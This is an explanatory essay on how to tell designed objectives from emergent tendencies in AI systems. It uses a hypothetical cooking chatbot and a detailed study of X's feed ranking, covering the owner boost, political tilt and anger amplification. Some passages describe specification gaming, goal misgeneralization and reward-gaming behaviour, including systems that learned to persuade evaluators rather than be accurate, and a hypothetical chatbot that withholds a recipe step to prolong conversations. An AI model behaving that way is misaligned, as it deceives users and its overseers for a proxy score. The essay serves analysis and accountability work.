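# Telling designed objectives from emergent tendencies in deployed AI systems

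## What it means to say a behaviour was designed or emerged

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as social media feeds, chatbots and programs that sort job applications often show regular patterns of behaviour whose origin is unclear. A pattern may be a *designed objective*, a result that the people who built or run the system meant it to produce, or an *emergent tendency*, which nobody chose and which arose from training, data or optimization. The difference affects who should answer for the pattern. It also affects how to fix it, because a company that never chose a behaviour has to find its source before it can remove it.

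The uncertainty comes from how engineers build machine learning systems. They choose a model (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers), a body of data and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the model scores well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave.

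An emergent behaviour still has causes. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, distinguishes two senses of "emergent". In the strong sense, new causal forces appear at the level of the whole system and act on its parts. In the weak sense, the whole has properties that its parts lack, but these come only from how the parts fit together, as a house gives shelter and a single brick does not. Kim considers the predictive power of neural networks weakly emergent, since each output follows from the numbers in the model, the rules for combining them and the input. People chose the data, the measure of success and the release date, so a tendency that nobody chose still has human causes. Kim wants lawyers to study that "increasingly dispersed and distanced human causation" rather than the idea of an agency emerging inside the machine.

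### Four places where a behaviour can enter

Marlow is a hypothetical chatbot that a company offers to home cooks. It ends most of its answers by offering more help. After explaining how long to boil an egg, for example, it asks whether the user would like a breakfast plan for the week, and many users say yes and continue the conversation. This behaviour could have come from any of four sources.

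A programmer may have written a few lines of code that add a question to every finished answer. The language model that writes the answers then plays no part in adding the questions. Anyone with access to the code can find those lines and delete them.

The habit may also come from the objective that training optimized. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a *reward signal* scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. If cooks clicked thumbs-up a little more often on answers that ended with an offer, training would make the offers more common even though nobody had asked for them. The clicks are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that developers can hardly avoid proxies because human preferences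 are vague, vary with context and leave many edge cases unstated. Developers compensate by training in several stages, each with its own objective, so a chatbot has no single objective that an investigator could look up. Optimizing a proxy can produce results far from what developers want. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right but did not improve their accuracy.

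A model can learn the habit from its training data without being rewarded for it. A language model first learns from a very large body of text, then usually goes through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If Marlow's fine-tuning examples came from a cooking helpline whose staff ended every call by asking what else they could do, Marlow would learn the closing question along with the cooking advice. Examples can also affect behaviour well beyond their subject. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in other areas.

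Last, the habit may come from the *system prompt*, the written instructions that a developer places before the user's text and that the user usually does not see. The instruction "Always suggest a next step" would produce it. "Be a lively companion in the kitchen" might also produce it, though its author may never have thought about closing offers, because a model has to interpret instructions and can do so in ways the author did not have in mind.

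Knowing how a behaviour entered a system is not enough to establish whether anyone wanted it. A company can choose a reward because it expects it to produce closing offers, and a hand-written rule can have effects its programmer did not expect.

A developer who knows what behaviour they want can still get something else, and researchers have named two ways this happens. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who copies another student's homework to earn a reward for good work. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use *goal misgeneralization* to describe a system competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. This can happen even when the specification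 is correct, because an unwanted goal may fit the training situations as well as the intended one does.

A bad result is weak evidence of a badly chosen objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophes, makes the general point that investigators need to work out whether a failure came from specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these before they blame the objective.

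### The foreseen side effect

A third category, the *foreseen side effect*, falls between the designed objective and the emergent tendency. It is an effect that developers did not seek but knew about, or could have predicted, and let continue. Suppose Marlow's offers lead some households to plan, and buy, far more food than they eat. The company's analysts report the waste in March. The managers do not want the waste, but they like the usage figures and change nothing.

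Most disputes about AI behaviour are over whether knowingly tolerating an effect amounts to having it as a purpose, so the two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree. A critic points out that the company knew about the food waste and carried on. The company answers that it never wanted anyone to throw food away, and both statements are true. Criminal law has long distinguished knowledge from purpose. Gervais and Nay recount in *The Phantom Agent* that the US Model Penal Code ranks culpable states of mind as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

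The category is also wide. It includes both the manager who read the March report and the manager who never ordered the study that would have revealed the waste, though few people would blame them equally. An effect can also enter the category without any change to the system. If nobody could have predicted the waste before March, it was not a foreseen side effect until then, so a claim that a company "allowed" a behaviour needs a date.

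### The developer's intention and the system's goal

The discussion so far concerns what people wanted and knew. Whether the system itself pursues a result as a goal is a separate question. It may pursue a result that nobody wanted, or produce a result that people wanted without pursuing it as a goal.

Legal scholars have begun to consider a system's apparent intent separately from its developer's. Gervais and Nay ask how law should handle conduct that looks purposeful when no person intended the particular act, and they answer without attributing consciousness to the machine. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) define a system's intentionality as a profile of observable behaviour with five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment (persistence across time and interruption) and coherence. An evaluator scores each from 0 to 4 and takes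 the average. No part of the score depends on what the developer intended, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the test. They also argue that design choices such as memory and planning depth determine how goal-directed a system is. A developer can therefore intend to build a system that pursues goals without intending the particular goal it ends up pursuing.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin sets a different condition, which looks at how the system learned. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares AlexNet, a program that labels images, with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. During training, AlexNet received the correct label after each image, and its answer had no effect on which image came next. DQN received only changes in the game score, and each of its moves altered the situation that it faced afterwards. DQN keeps an estimate,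 Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each move, training shifts that estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, γ is a factor that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the program's current estimate for the most promising move open to it in the situation it has now reached. A move that earns nothing now but opens the way to a high score gains value through the middle term, and over many games the credit travels back along the whole sequence of moves. The program comes to make certain moves because of what they lead to. Butlin holds that only systems with a history of this sort have goals. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and neither has a goal. A language model that has learned only to predict the next word falls on AlexNet's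 side of the line. Butlin adds that this is a minimal notion of a goal, far short of a person having an aim in mind.

Applied to Marlow, the two questions give four cases.

| | The system pursues the result as a goal | The system does not pursue it as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer intended the result** | The company rewards the model for whole conversations that end in a paid subscription. Marlow learns when to mention the subscription and when to wait. | A programmer adds a rule that prints the same closing question after every answer, in order to keep users in the conversation. |
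| **The developer did not intend the result** | The company rewards total time in conversation, as a proxy for helpfulness. Marlow learns to leave out a step of the recipe so that the cook has to come back and ask. | Marlow copies the closing question from helpline transcripts and asks it even after the user has said goodbye. |

The column a behaviour falls in affects how engineers can fix it. If Marlow copied its closing question from the transcripts, engineers can remove the habit by filtering out the question. If Marlow learned to prolong conversations and engineers block one tactic, other tactics that serve the same end may replace it. The row matters for assigning blame, and a company in the top row is not excused by the simplicity of its system.

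### Three views of what a feature is for

Arguments about design often turn into arguments about what a system, or some part of it, is "for". People use the word in at least three ways. Suppose that after training, a new version of Marlow makes closing offers that nobody requested. The company runs an A/B test, in which a random half of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Users of the new version send 6 percent more messages, and the company adopts it for everyone. What the closing offers are for depends on which meaning of the word is used.

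On one view, a behaviour's purpose is whatever its makers intended, so the answer depends on what the staff knew. If they saw only the overall figure, they intended more usage but not the closing offers, which they hadn't noticed. If an analyst traced the gain to the offers and the managers kept them for that reason, the offers have served a designed objective since that decision. This view fits how people ordinarily talk about responsibility, but it is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely see what a company's staff knew, and the staff may not have agreed among themselves.

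The British management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does offers a way round the secrecy. Beer repeated it in an address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), and meant it to correct explanations that begin from good intentions. Anil Dash defends a strong reading in *Systems* (2024), advising observers to start by assuming that a system's outputs are exactly what it was designed to produce. By this standard, the closing offers exist to increase messages, whatever the company says. But they also lengthen answers, use electricity and add to food waste, and the maxim gives no way to tell which of these effects is the purpose.

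The essayist Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in April 2025 on roughly this ground. The blog post *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025) quotes his remark that nobody applies it to airlines, whose purpose is plainly to carry passengers. People use it to argue, for instance, that police who solve few crimes must exist to tolerate crime. Alexander answered readers' objections in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the initials of the maxim). One reader proposed that once the operators of a system have weighed its side effects and accepted them, those effects are as much a part of its purpose as the benefits. That would eliminate the category of foreseen side effects. Alexander replied by comparing New York's buses, which carry people and emit carbon dioxide, with an imaginary city department that exists to emit carbon dioxide through pipes along which people sometimes ride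 motorcycles. Both systems do both things, so describing how they differ requires saying which effect each is meant to produce. He also argued that knowing a system's purpose helps predict its behaviour even when it keeps failing to achieve that purpose. Someone who knows that Iran's intelligence service is trying to keep Israeli spies out will predict its next steps better than someone who looks only at its record.

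Alexander did accept the weaker claim that if a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, people should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. He objects to the slogan because it presents this possibility as the only one. He also allowed that it is reasonable to speak of purpose in Beer's sense when a system is undesigned and has no humans in it. A habit that arises inside a trained model comes close to that description, though the company around the model does not.

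A third view comes from the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 article on functions, which, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993) in *Functions*, "decisively re-oriented" the philosophical debate. On this view, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. For example, cars have windscreen wipers because wipers remove water (*Function and Teleology*). Hearts make throbbing sounds and pump blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Marlow's closing offers survived the test because they raised usage, so raising usage is their function, even if no employee ever noticed the offers. If the new version had also used more exclamation marks, with no effect on anyone, they would have survived too but would have no function.

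Wright's account counts too many things as functions. Butlin retells a counterexample from Christopher Boorse: a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, yet nobody would call poisoning repairers the leak's function. A software bug that persists because it crashes the error-reporting tool would be a similar case. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in accepting that natural selection and learning from feedback give rise to functions. An A/B test closely resembles these processes. The product's users are its environment, their messages are its inputs, its answers are its outputs, and the usage figures are the feedback that determines which features stay.

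Functions in this sense can also change. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) give the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds for children. In their view, WD-40 is still a product for displacing water, although many people lubricate hinges with it, because the manufacturer never reworked it for that use. They conclude that a language model optimized by further training to answer questions is more than a predictor of the next word. By the same reasoning, Marlow's offers would take on a new function if the company began to tune them to sell saucepans.

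Wright's account explains why a feature persists but leaves open whether anybody wanted it. "The offers are there because they increase engagement" and "nobody designed them to increase engagement" can both be true of the same product. A claim that a behaviour was designed is a claim about what its makers intended. Beer's maxim is more useful as a prompt to look for such an intention.

### What each kind of evidence can show

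Memos, test reports and staff testimony are the most direct evidence of intention. They can establish what people wanted, what they knew and when they learned it. Alexander illustrates their value with the US ban on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. The ban's effects alone could reflect a wish to slow Chinese AI or a wish to spare China from inferior products, but officials' stated aims and the record of who lobbied them quickly rule out the second. Staff have reasons to shade their accounts, however, and the lack of a memo is weak evidence that there was no intention. Gervais and Nay note that courts ordinarily infer intent from conduct and circumstances. A document can also record a wish that had no effect. A manager at Marlow's company may have asked for "stickier" answers in an email that no engineer acted on, while the offers came from the transcripts. An email also can't establish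 whether the trained model pursues a goal.

Outsiders usually have to begin by comparing outputs. They can put the same hundred questions to Marlow, to a rival and to last year's Marlow, or pose as different kinds of user, and count the closing offers. This can establish that a pattern is real, how large it is and whom it affects, but it cannot by itself identify the source, because a rule, a reward, a set of transcripts or a line in the system prompt could each produce the same counts. Individual outputs are even weaker evidence about goals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews models that score each intermediate step of a system's reasoning. It finds good evidence, mostly from mathematics, that they help to supervise steps that someone can check locally, but no demonstration that they detect a system pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions.

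An investigator can look for the source of a behaviour by changing one possible cause and holding the others fixed. If Marlow's offers stop when engineers delete a line of the system prompt and return when they restore it, the line is a cause. If the offers continue, the line may still have contributed, since the transcripts could be sufficient on their own, and the engineers would have to remove both. The same method can test a system's goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. During training, seeking the coin and going to the spot produced the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. No number of trials with the coin in its usual place would have revealed this. Experiments on deployed products usually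 need the company's cooperation, however, and even if they show that a line in the prompt produces the offers, they do not show why somebody wrote it.

Investigators can also inspect a system's internals. They can read the code of a hand-written rule, or study a trained network using *interpretability*, a set of methods for working out what a model represents and computes from its internal activity. Kim explains that "black box" refers to how little people can tell about the way a network's numbers and operations translate into meaning, and interpretability research tries to reduce that ignorance. Researchers examining Marlow might find internal activity that rises when a user seems about to leave, and might find that suppressing it makes the offers disappear. That would be evidence that the model uses the offers to keep people in the conversation, although a model can represent a fact without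 pursuing anything. It would not show whether the developers intended the habit, because a company that wanted it and a company that did not could train identical networks.

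## X's feed: a boost for the owner, a political tilt and posts that anger users

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. Its users can choose between two feeds. One shows recent posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The default feed, "For you", adds posts from other accounts, and software ranks all the posts separately for each user. An outsider can see what the software changed by collecting both feeds from the same person at the same moment.

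Researchers have made that comparison several times, and leaks, published code and a former executive's statement add some evidence from inside the company. Together, this evidence shows that the feed boosts Musk's own posts, tilts towards conservative politics and tends to show people posts that make them angry. Each of these effects may strengthen the others, but they did not all start in the same way.

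### How the feed orders posts

X uses *engagement-based ranking*, which means ordering posts by the predicted chance that a user will like, reply to, share or dwell on them. Twitter published much of the code on 31 March 2023, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For each candidate post, models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

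score = w(like) × P(like) + w(repost) × P(repost) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top of the feed. Engineers choose the weights, while the models learn the probabilities from users' behavior. A large weight on replies is therefore a decision by engineers, but the models can learn which posts attract replies without anyone at the company needing to know.

Other code can change the score afterwards. In 2023 the software multiplied a post's score by two to four if it came from a paying subscriber, then called a Twitter Blue member. Narayanan warns that this doesn't mean two to four times the audience, because a post's reach depends on the other posts competing for the same places in the feed and on how users respond.

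The release left out the trained models and the data behind them, which an investigator would most need, because Twitter could not publish them without violating users' privacy. Outsiders therefore cannot run the ranker and see which posts it favours. Twitter also kept the weights outside the main code because engineers adjust them often, and it had already changed them once by the time Narayanan wrote. In 2026 xAI, Musk's AI company, published a rebuilt version. According to its documentation, quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, engineers had removed "every single hand-engineered feature". The new model learns from behaviour much of what programmers used to write as rules, but people still set the weights.

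### The owner's multiplier

On 12 February 2023 Musk and President Joe Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles, who were playing in the Super Bowl. Biden's post drew nearly 29 million views, and Musk's drew a little over 9.1 million before he deleted it. *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, published two days later by the technology newsletter Platformer, draws on interviews and internal documents. It reports that Musk flew back to California on the night of the game to demand an explanation, that his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem, and that about 80 people worked on it. According to the report, by Monday afternoon they had deployed code that multiplied the score of every Musk post by 1,000 and exempted his posts from quality filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Staff called it a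 "power user multiplier", but it applied only to Musk. When the report appeared, the company had lowered the factor but not removed it.

Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* that Musk called Platformer's article "bogus" and blamed a departing employee, whom he did not name. Musk wrote that his likes and views over the previous six months showed no boost "above normal levels", and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. Platformer's reporters stood by their account.

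The bug could explain part of what users saw that Monday, since Musk replies to people constantly and many users reported feeds full of his posts and replies. But it would have lifted everybody's replies, and it does not explain the documents. His six-month comparison is also weaker than it looks. Some engineers had estimated that his posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have under the ordinary system, so a boost that made up the shortfall would have returned his totals to their old level. The same estimate supports Musk a little, because it means there may have been a real fault to repair, although a multiplier of 1,000 for a single account is a strange way to repair it.

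The code that Twitter published six weeks later contained no multiplier for Musk, but it did contain a label, "author_is_elon". In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Solomon Messing (2023), who had worked at Twitter, found that the label fed measurements into the system the company used to test new features, so staff could check how a proposed change would affect Musk before they released it. The label did not itself boost Musk's posts, but Messing thought it was consistent with the reports of a boost, because engineers who had built one would want to measure how it performed.

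The best outside measurement uses data that happened to be collected at the right time. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the chronological and algorithmic feeds of 806 American users for a study of emotion in posts, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) later used the same data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to find which accounts gained from the ranking. Because most participants leaned left, the researchers matched the 188 right-leaning ones with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179, a rise from 25 to 48 percent. The US president's official account, which came second in both feeds, fell from 74 people to 68. No other account gained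 half as many readers as Musk did.

That is what a boost would produce, and it also shows that a thousandfold increase in score is far from a thousandfold increase in audience. But it does not isolate the multiplier's effect. Musk would probably have gained something anyway, because his was the account that most participants followed and his posts attract the kind of engagement that the ordinary formula rewards. Efstratiou and colleagues pooled the whole period, but comparing the days before and after 13 February would have been clearer.

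The February 2023 boost was a designed objective, and the evidence for this is strong. Named people asked for a particular result, and engineers wrote code to produce it. The main weakness is that Platformer's sources are anonymous and the company never released the code.

Whether something similar happened in 2024 is much less clear. Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July of that year, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers, compared engagement with Musk's posts and with those of other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October. They first looked for a break in the figures with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far each observation lies above or below the average. While a series hovers around one level the total stays roughly flat, and when the level shifts the total begins to climb or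 fall. The break in Musk's figures came at about the date of the endorsement. They then estimated how much more Musk had gained than the others:

extra gain = (Musk after − Musk before) − (others after − others before)

Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that Musk's posts averaged about 4.4 million more views than those from the comparison accounts before the break. After the break, they gained roughly another 6.4 million views beyond the general rise.

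| | Change in views | Change in reposts | Change in likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Musk** | +138% | +238% | +186% |
| **Other prominent political accounts** | +57% | +152% | +130% |

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the accounts equally, such as a surge of interest in politics after the shooting, but not anything that affected Musk alone. On the day of the supposed change in the software, he also became one of the most prominent figures in the campaign, so more people would have wanted to read him whatever the ranking did. The percentages don't settle whether the ranking or this added interest caused his growth. Musk's likes grew faster than his views, which suggests that his new readers were interested and that X was not simply pushing his posts at people who ignored them, but the gap between likes and views was wider for the other accounts.

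X had also restricted researchers' access to data, so the sample may be missing posts. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody can know whether X changed the ranking unless they have access to its systems. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the paper for Iyer, thought it was hard to tell an intentional change from "a quirk of a warped algorithm". The earlier episode makes a second boost more believable, since it shows Musk was willing to order one and his engineers could build it overnight. The 2024 boost remains a suspicion because nobody has produced a document or a witness for it.

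### The tilt to the right

The political tilt is older than Musk's ownership. Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, and a team of company staff and academics led by Ferenc Huszár published an experiment on it in 2022. The experiment randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed. According to a summary by Efstratiou and colleagues, the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, in data from the United States and other countries. Huszár's team found no evidence that the algorithm amplified politically extreme groups.

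The most informative later study is a field experiment from the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Without help from X, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who finished answered questions about politics, and several hundred also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds.

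Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed, while liberal posts rose from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. Liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, so "tilt" here means that conservative posts gained more from the ranking. Other changes were larger. Posts by news organizations fell by 58 percent, and posts by political activists rose by 27 percent, with gains on both sides. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed.

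The effects on opinion depended on which feed people had been using. About a quarter of the participants started on the chronological feed. Those whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed ended up more conservative than those who stayed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, which is small compared with how widely people's answers varied. The group that moved was 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party identification and their hostility to the other side did not change.

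Switching people the other way, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, had no detectable effect on their politics. Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Participants new to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists it showed them. Those who left the algorithmic feed kept following the same accounts, so turning off the ranking did not undo its earlier influence. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study began and could differ in ways the survey did not measure.

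Random assignment makes this good evidence of how the feed affects people. But the experiment doesn't show why the feed leans as it does, because the researchers compared the whole ranking system, with whatever weights and special rules it had that summer, against no ranking.

Efstratiou and colleagues tried to find the reason. They scored 2,667 accounts by how many more or fewer participants saw them in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Right-leaning accounts scored higher on average. They then ran a regression, which estimates the contribution of each characteristic while holding the others constant. They included each account's political leaning, its followers and verification status, how often it posted about politics, how often it posted "agitating" material that stirred up conflict, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it since buying the company.

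After accounting for all these factors, leaning right made no difference to reach compared with being politically neutral (p = 0.92; a value near 1 means the data show no sign of an effect). Posting agitating material was associated with wider reach. Attention from Musk had the largest association, about 1.5 extra users out of 376. The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained more from their behavior and Musk's attention than from their politics, though they note that their results are not necessarily causal.

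After all the controls, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones (p < 0.001). The left's remaining disadvantage fits that conclusion poorly, and some characteristic that the study did not measure may explain it.

The political tilt could have been designed even though right-leaning accounts' advantage vanished in the regression, because a design could work through the factors the regression holds constant. When Musk replies to someone, people who see his reply may also see the post he answered. If engineers boost his reach, they also boost the reach of the people he replies to, and he interacts more with right-leaning accounts. He had interacted with 99 of the 588 right-leaning accounts in the analysis, about 17 percent, and with 28 of the 671 left-leaning ones, about 4 percent. If each interaction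 brought one and a half extra users, his attention added about 0.25 users to the average right-leaning account and 0.06 to the average left-leaning one. A rule that boosted only Musk would then have produced a political tilt, and a regression that controls for his attention would remove that part of the tilt.

The same point applies to agitating posts. On average, 30 percent of a right-leaning account's posts were agitating, compared with 22 percent of a left-leaning account's. If the ranking rewards posts that start arguments, a decision about how much to value replies will help one side more than the other. The controls are good evidence against a crude design in which the software looks up an account's politics and promotes conservatives, but they can't show whether anyone chose the multiplier or the weights knowing whom they would help.

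Causation could also run the other way, because Musk may notice and answer accounts that are already spreading quickly. The company could measure how much he contributed by recomputing the same feeds without the multiplier, but outsiders cannot.

Other evidence on the tilt is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic compared Republican and Democratic accounts over 56,184 posts in the second part of their 2024 study. Republican accounts started with more views and gained about 952,000 more after mid-July, but Iyer notes that reposts showed no significant partisan difference and that the evidence was less compelling than for Musk's own account. Researchers who studied X users' values reported in a 2026 study, which they described in Stuff, that the feed was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. Those themes suit many conservative accounts, though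 the researchers measured values, not party.

The oldest part of the tilt looks like an emergent tendency. It appeared under owners with no known wish to help the right, in a system that ranked posts by predicted engagement. By 2022 at the latest, it had become a foreseen side effect, because Twitter's own researchers had published the finding. The company could still monitor the tilt in 2023. Messing found that the code from that year recorded how often the system served posts from lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans, apparently so that staff could check whether a new feature treated the two groups equally. Twitter deleted that code from the public version soon after people noticed it, so it is unclear whether the measurements continued.

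Some of the political tilt may have been designed under Musk's ownership. The multiplier probably contributed to the tilt in February 2023, but there is no public evidence that he or his staff built it to do so, and Platformer describes the episode as being about his own popularity. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment about a year before he endorsed Trump.

### Posts that make people angry

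Milli and colleagues found that X's ranking amplified anger more than any other emotion, though nobody has reported an order to show users more posts that anger them, and no published rule mentions anger. They showed each participant the first ten posts from each of two feeds, algorithmic and chronological, shuffled together. For each post, they asked what the author seemed to feel, how the post made the participant feel, and whether the participant wanted to see posts like it. Posts from the algorithmic feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. The algorithmic feed also contained more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

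The study aimed to separate what people's behaviour suggests they want (*revealed preferences*) from what they say they want when asked (*stated preferences*). Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform when they use the algorithmic feed, which suggests that they prefer it. But participants rated its posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement was therefore a misleading proxy for which political posts users wanted to see.

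The weights show how this can happen. Messing reports that when Twitter first published them, a like counted half as much as a repost and a reply counted as much as 27 reposts. The company soon halved the reply weight. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, and Social Media Today lists the same reply weight from the company's documentation.

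Suppose that Ruth, who votes Democratic, opens the app when two posts are competing for the top place. One is a friend's photograph of a newly finished garden shed. The other is from a Republican politician, whom she follows to keep an eye on him, and says that Democratic voters hate their country. The models have learned from her history that she often likes her friends' photographs but rarely says much about them, and that she almost never likes this politician's posts but sometimes argues with him. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the weights are the revised ones from 2023.

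| | Like (weight 0.5) | Repost (weight 1) | Reply (weight 13.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friend's shed** | 20% → 0.100 | 3% → 0.030 | 1% → 0.135 | 0.265 |
| **Politician's insult** | 1% → 0.005 | 0.5% → 0.005 | 5% → 0.675 | 0.685 |

The insult scores much higher than the shed, although Ruth is far more likely to enjoy the shed. The gap would be wider if replies had the weight of 27 that Twitter first published. With these probabilities, the shed ranks first only if the weight on replies is below 3. The calculation doesn't refer to anger or politics, and the models need no concept of either. They only have to predict correctly that Ruth will reply. If she does, her reply becomes further evidence that such posts interest her.

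A comment in X's 2026 code describes the weights as reflecting both how much X values an action and how often it happens, as the marketing agency Foreground Digital points out in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). A large weight on replies therefore does not prove that engineers valued them 27 times as much as likes. Replies are rare and would hardly affect the total without a large weight, so an engineer could pick 13.5 just to make them count, without thinking about quarrels.

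The full formula also contains negative terms, which could have protected Ruth. The agency's list of weights for August 2026 includes 5 for a reply and −43.2 for tapping "not interested". With a reply weight of 5, the insult scores 0.26 and the shed post 0.18. If the models also predicted a 1 in 500 chance of a "not interested" tap on the insult, its score would fall to about 0.17, below the shed post's. Anger can therefore raise or lower a post's score, depending on how angry users respond, and many of them argue instead of muting.

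*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) found signs of the same process in real feeds. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and collected both of each user's feeds through a browser extension. Each participant completed a standard psychological survey of 19 values, such as tolerance, humility and hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts on the same scale. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values.

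The mismatch came mainly from replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), participants mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with and replied to things they disagreed with. Replies were only 6.8 percent of their interactions, but they would have supplied between half and two thirds of the weighted total if the 2023 weights still applied and the other interactions were all likes and reposts. X may have changed the weights before the study, and the study was observational, so it could not show what would have happened if people had replied less. Ziv Epstein, the first author, claimed only "some evidence" that the system learns more from replies. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein explains that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure.

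The pattern was stronger among Democrats, which could help explain the political tilt. If Democrats often argue with conservative posts, a ranker that counts replies will show them more of those posts, even if nothing in the system favors conservatives. Consistent with this, Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' algorithmic feeds about twice as often as the accounts they followed would predict, and in Republicans' feeds only 13 percent more often. But Democrats followed few such accounts, which inflates the ratio. As a share of the whole feed, the increase was about 7 percentage points for Democrats and 6 for Republicans. Epstein declined to say why Democrats were more affected, since X may just carry more right-wing material.

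After 404 Media published its article, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in a post on X that the system no longer favoured replies in the way the study described. He confirmed that it once had, that the part of the software that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger to attract attention), and that "we were aware" of the effect of angry replies. He said that in July 2026 the company gave the reply predictor a fifteenfold boost for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

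The weights that Foreground Digital lists for the following month probably include the same change. When two users follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply rises by 15, from 5 to 20. That is a fourfold increase, not a fifteenfold one, so Bier may have been speaking loosely or describing another setting. In Ruth's case, the change would be enough to lift her friend's post about the shed to 0.33, above the politician's insult, which would stay at 0.26. X still rewards replies, but it gives the largest reward to those most likely to be friendly.

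Bier's statement is rare evidence of what people inside the company knew. He had an interest in describing the problem as solved, and he published no data on the size of the improvement, but he had less reason to volunteer that X had known about the problem. By his account, the anger was a foreseen side effect, and it fits that category more firmly than the other two patterns do. Bier did not say when the company became aware of it, but anyone there could have read the findings of Milli and colleagues from 2023 onwards. If staff knew by then, they let the effect continue for about three years.

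X kept a ranking system that raised usage, and raising usage is the system's function on Larry Wright's account. A harsher reading is that the company wanted the anger too, because it kept people on the platform. No memo or witness has shown that anyone valued the anger itself, and the 2026 change suggests that by then the company preferred replies without the anger.

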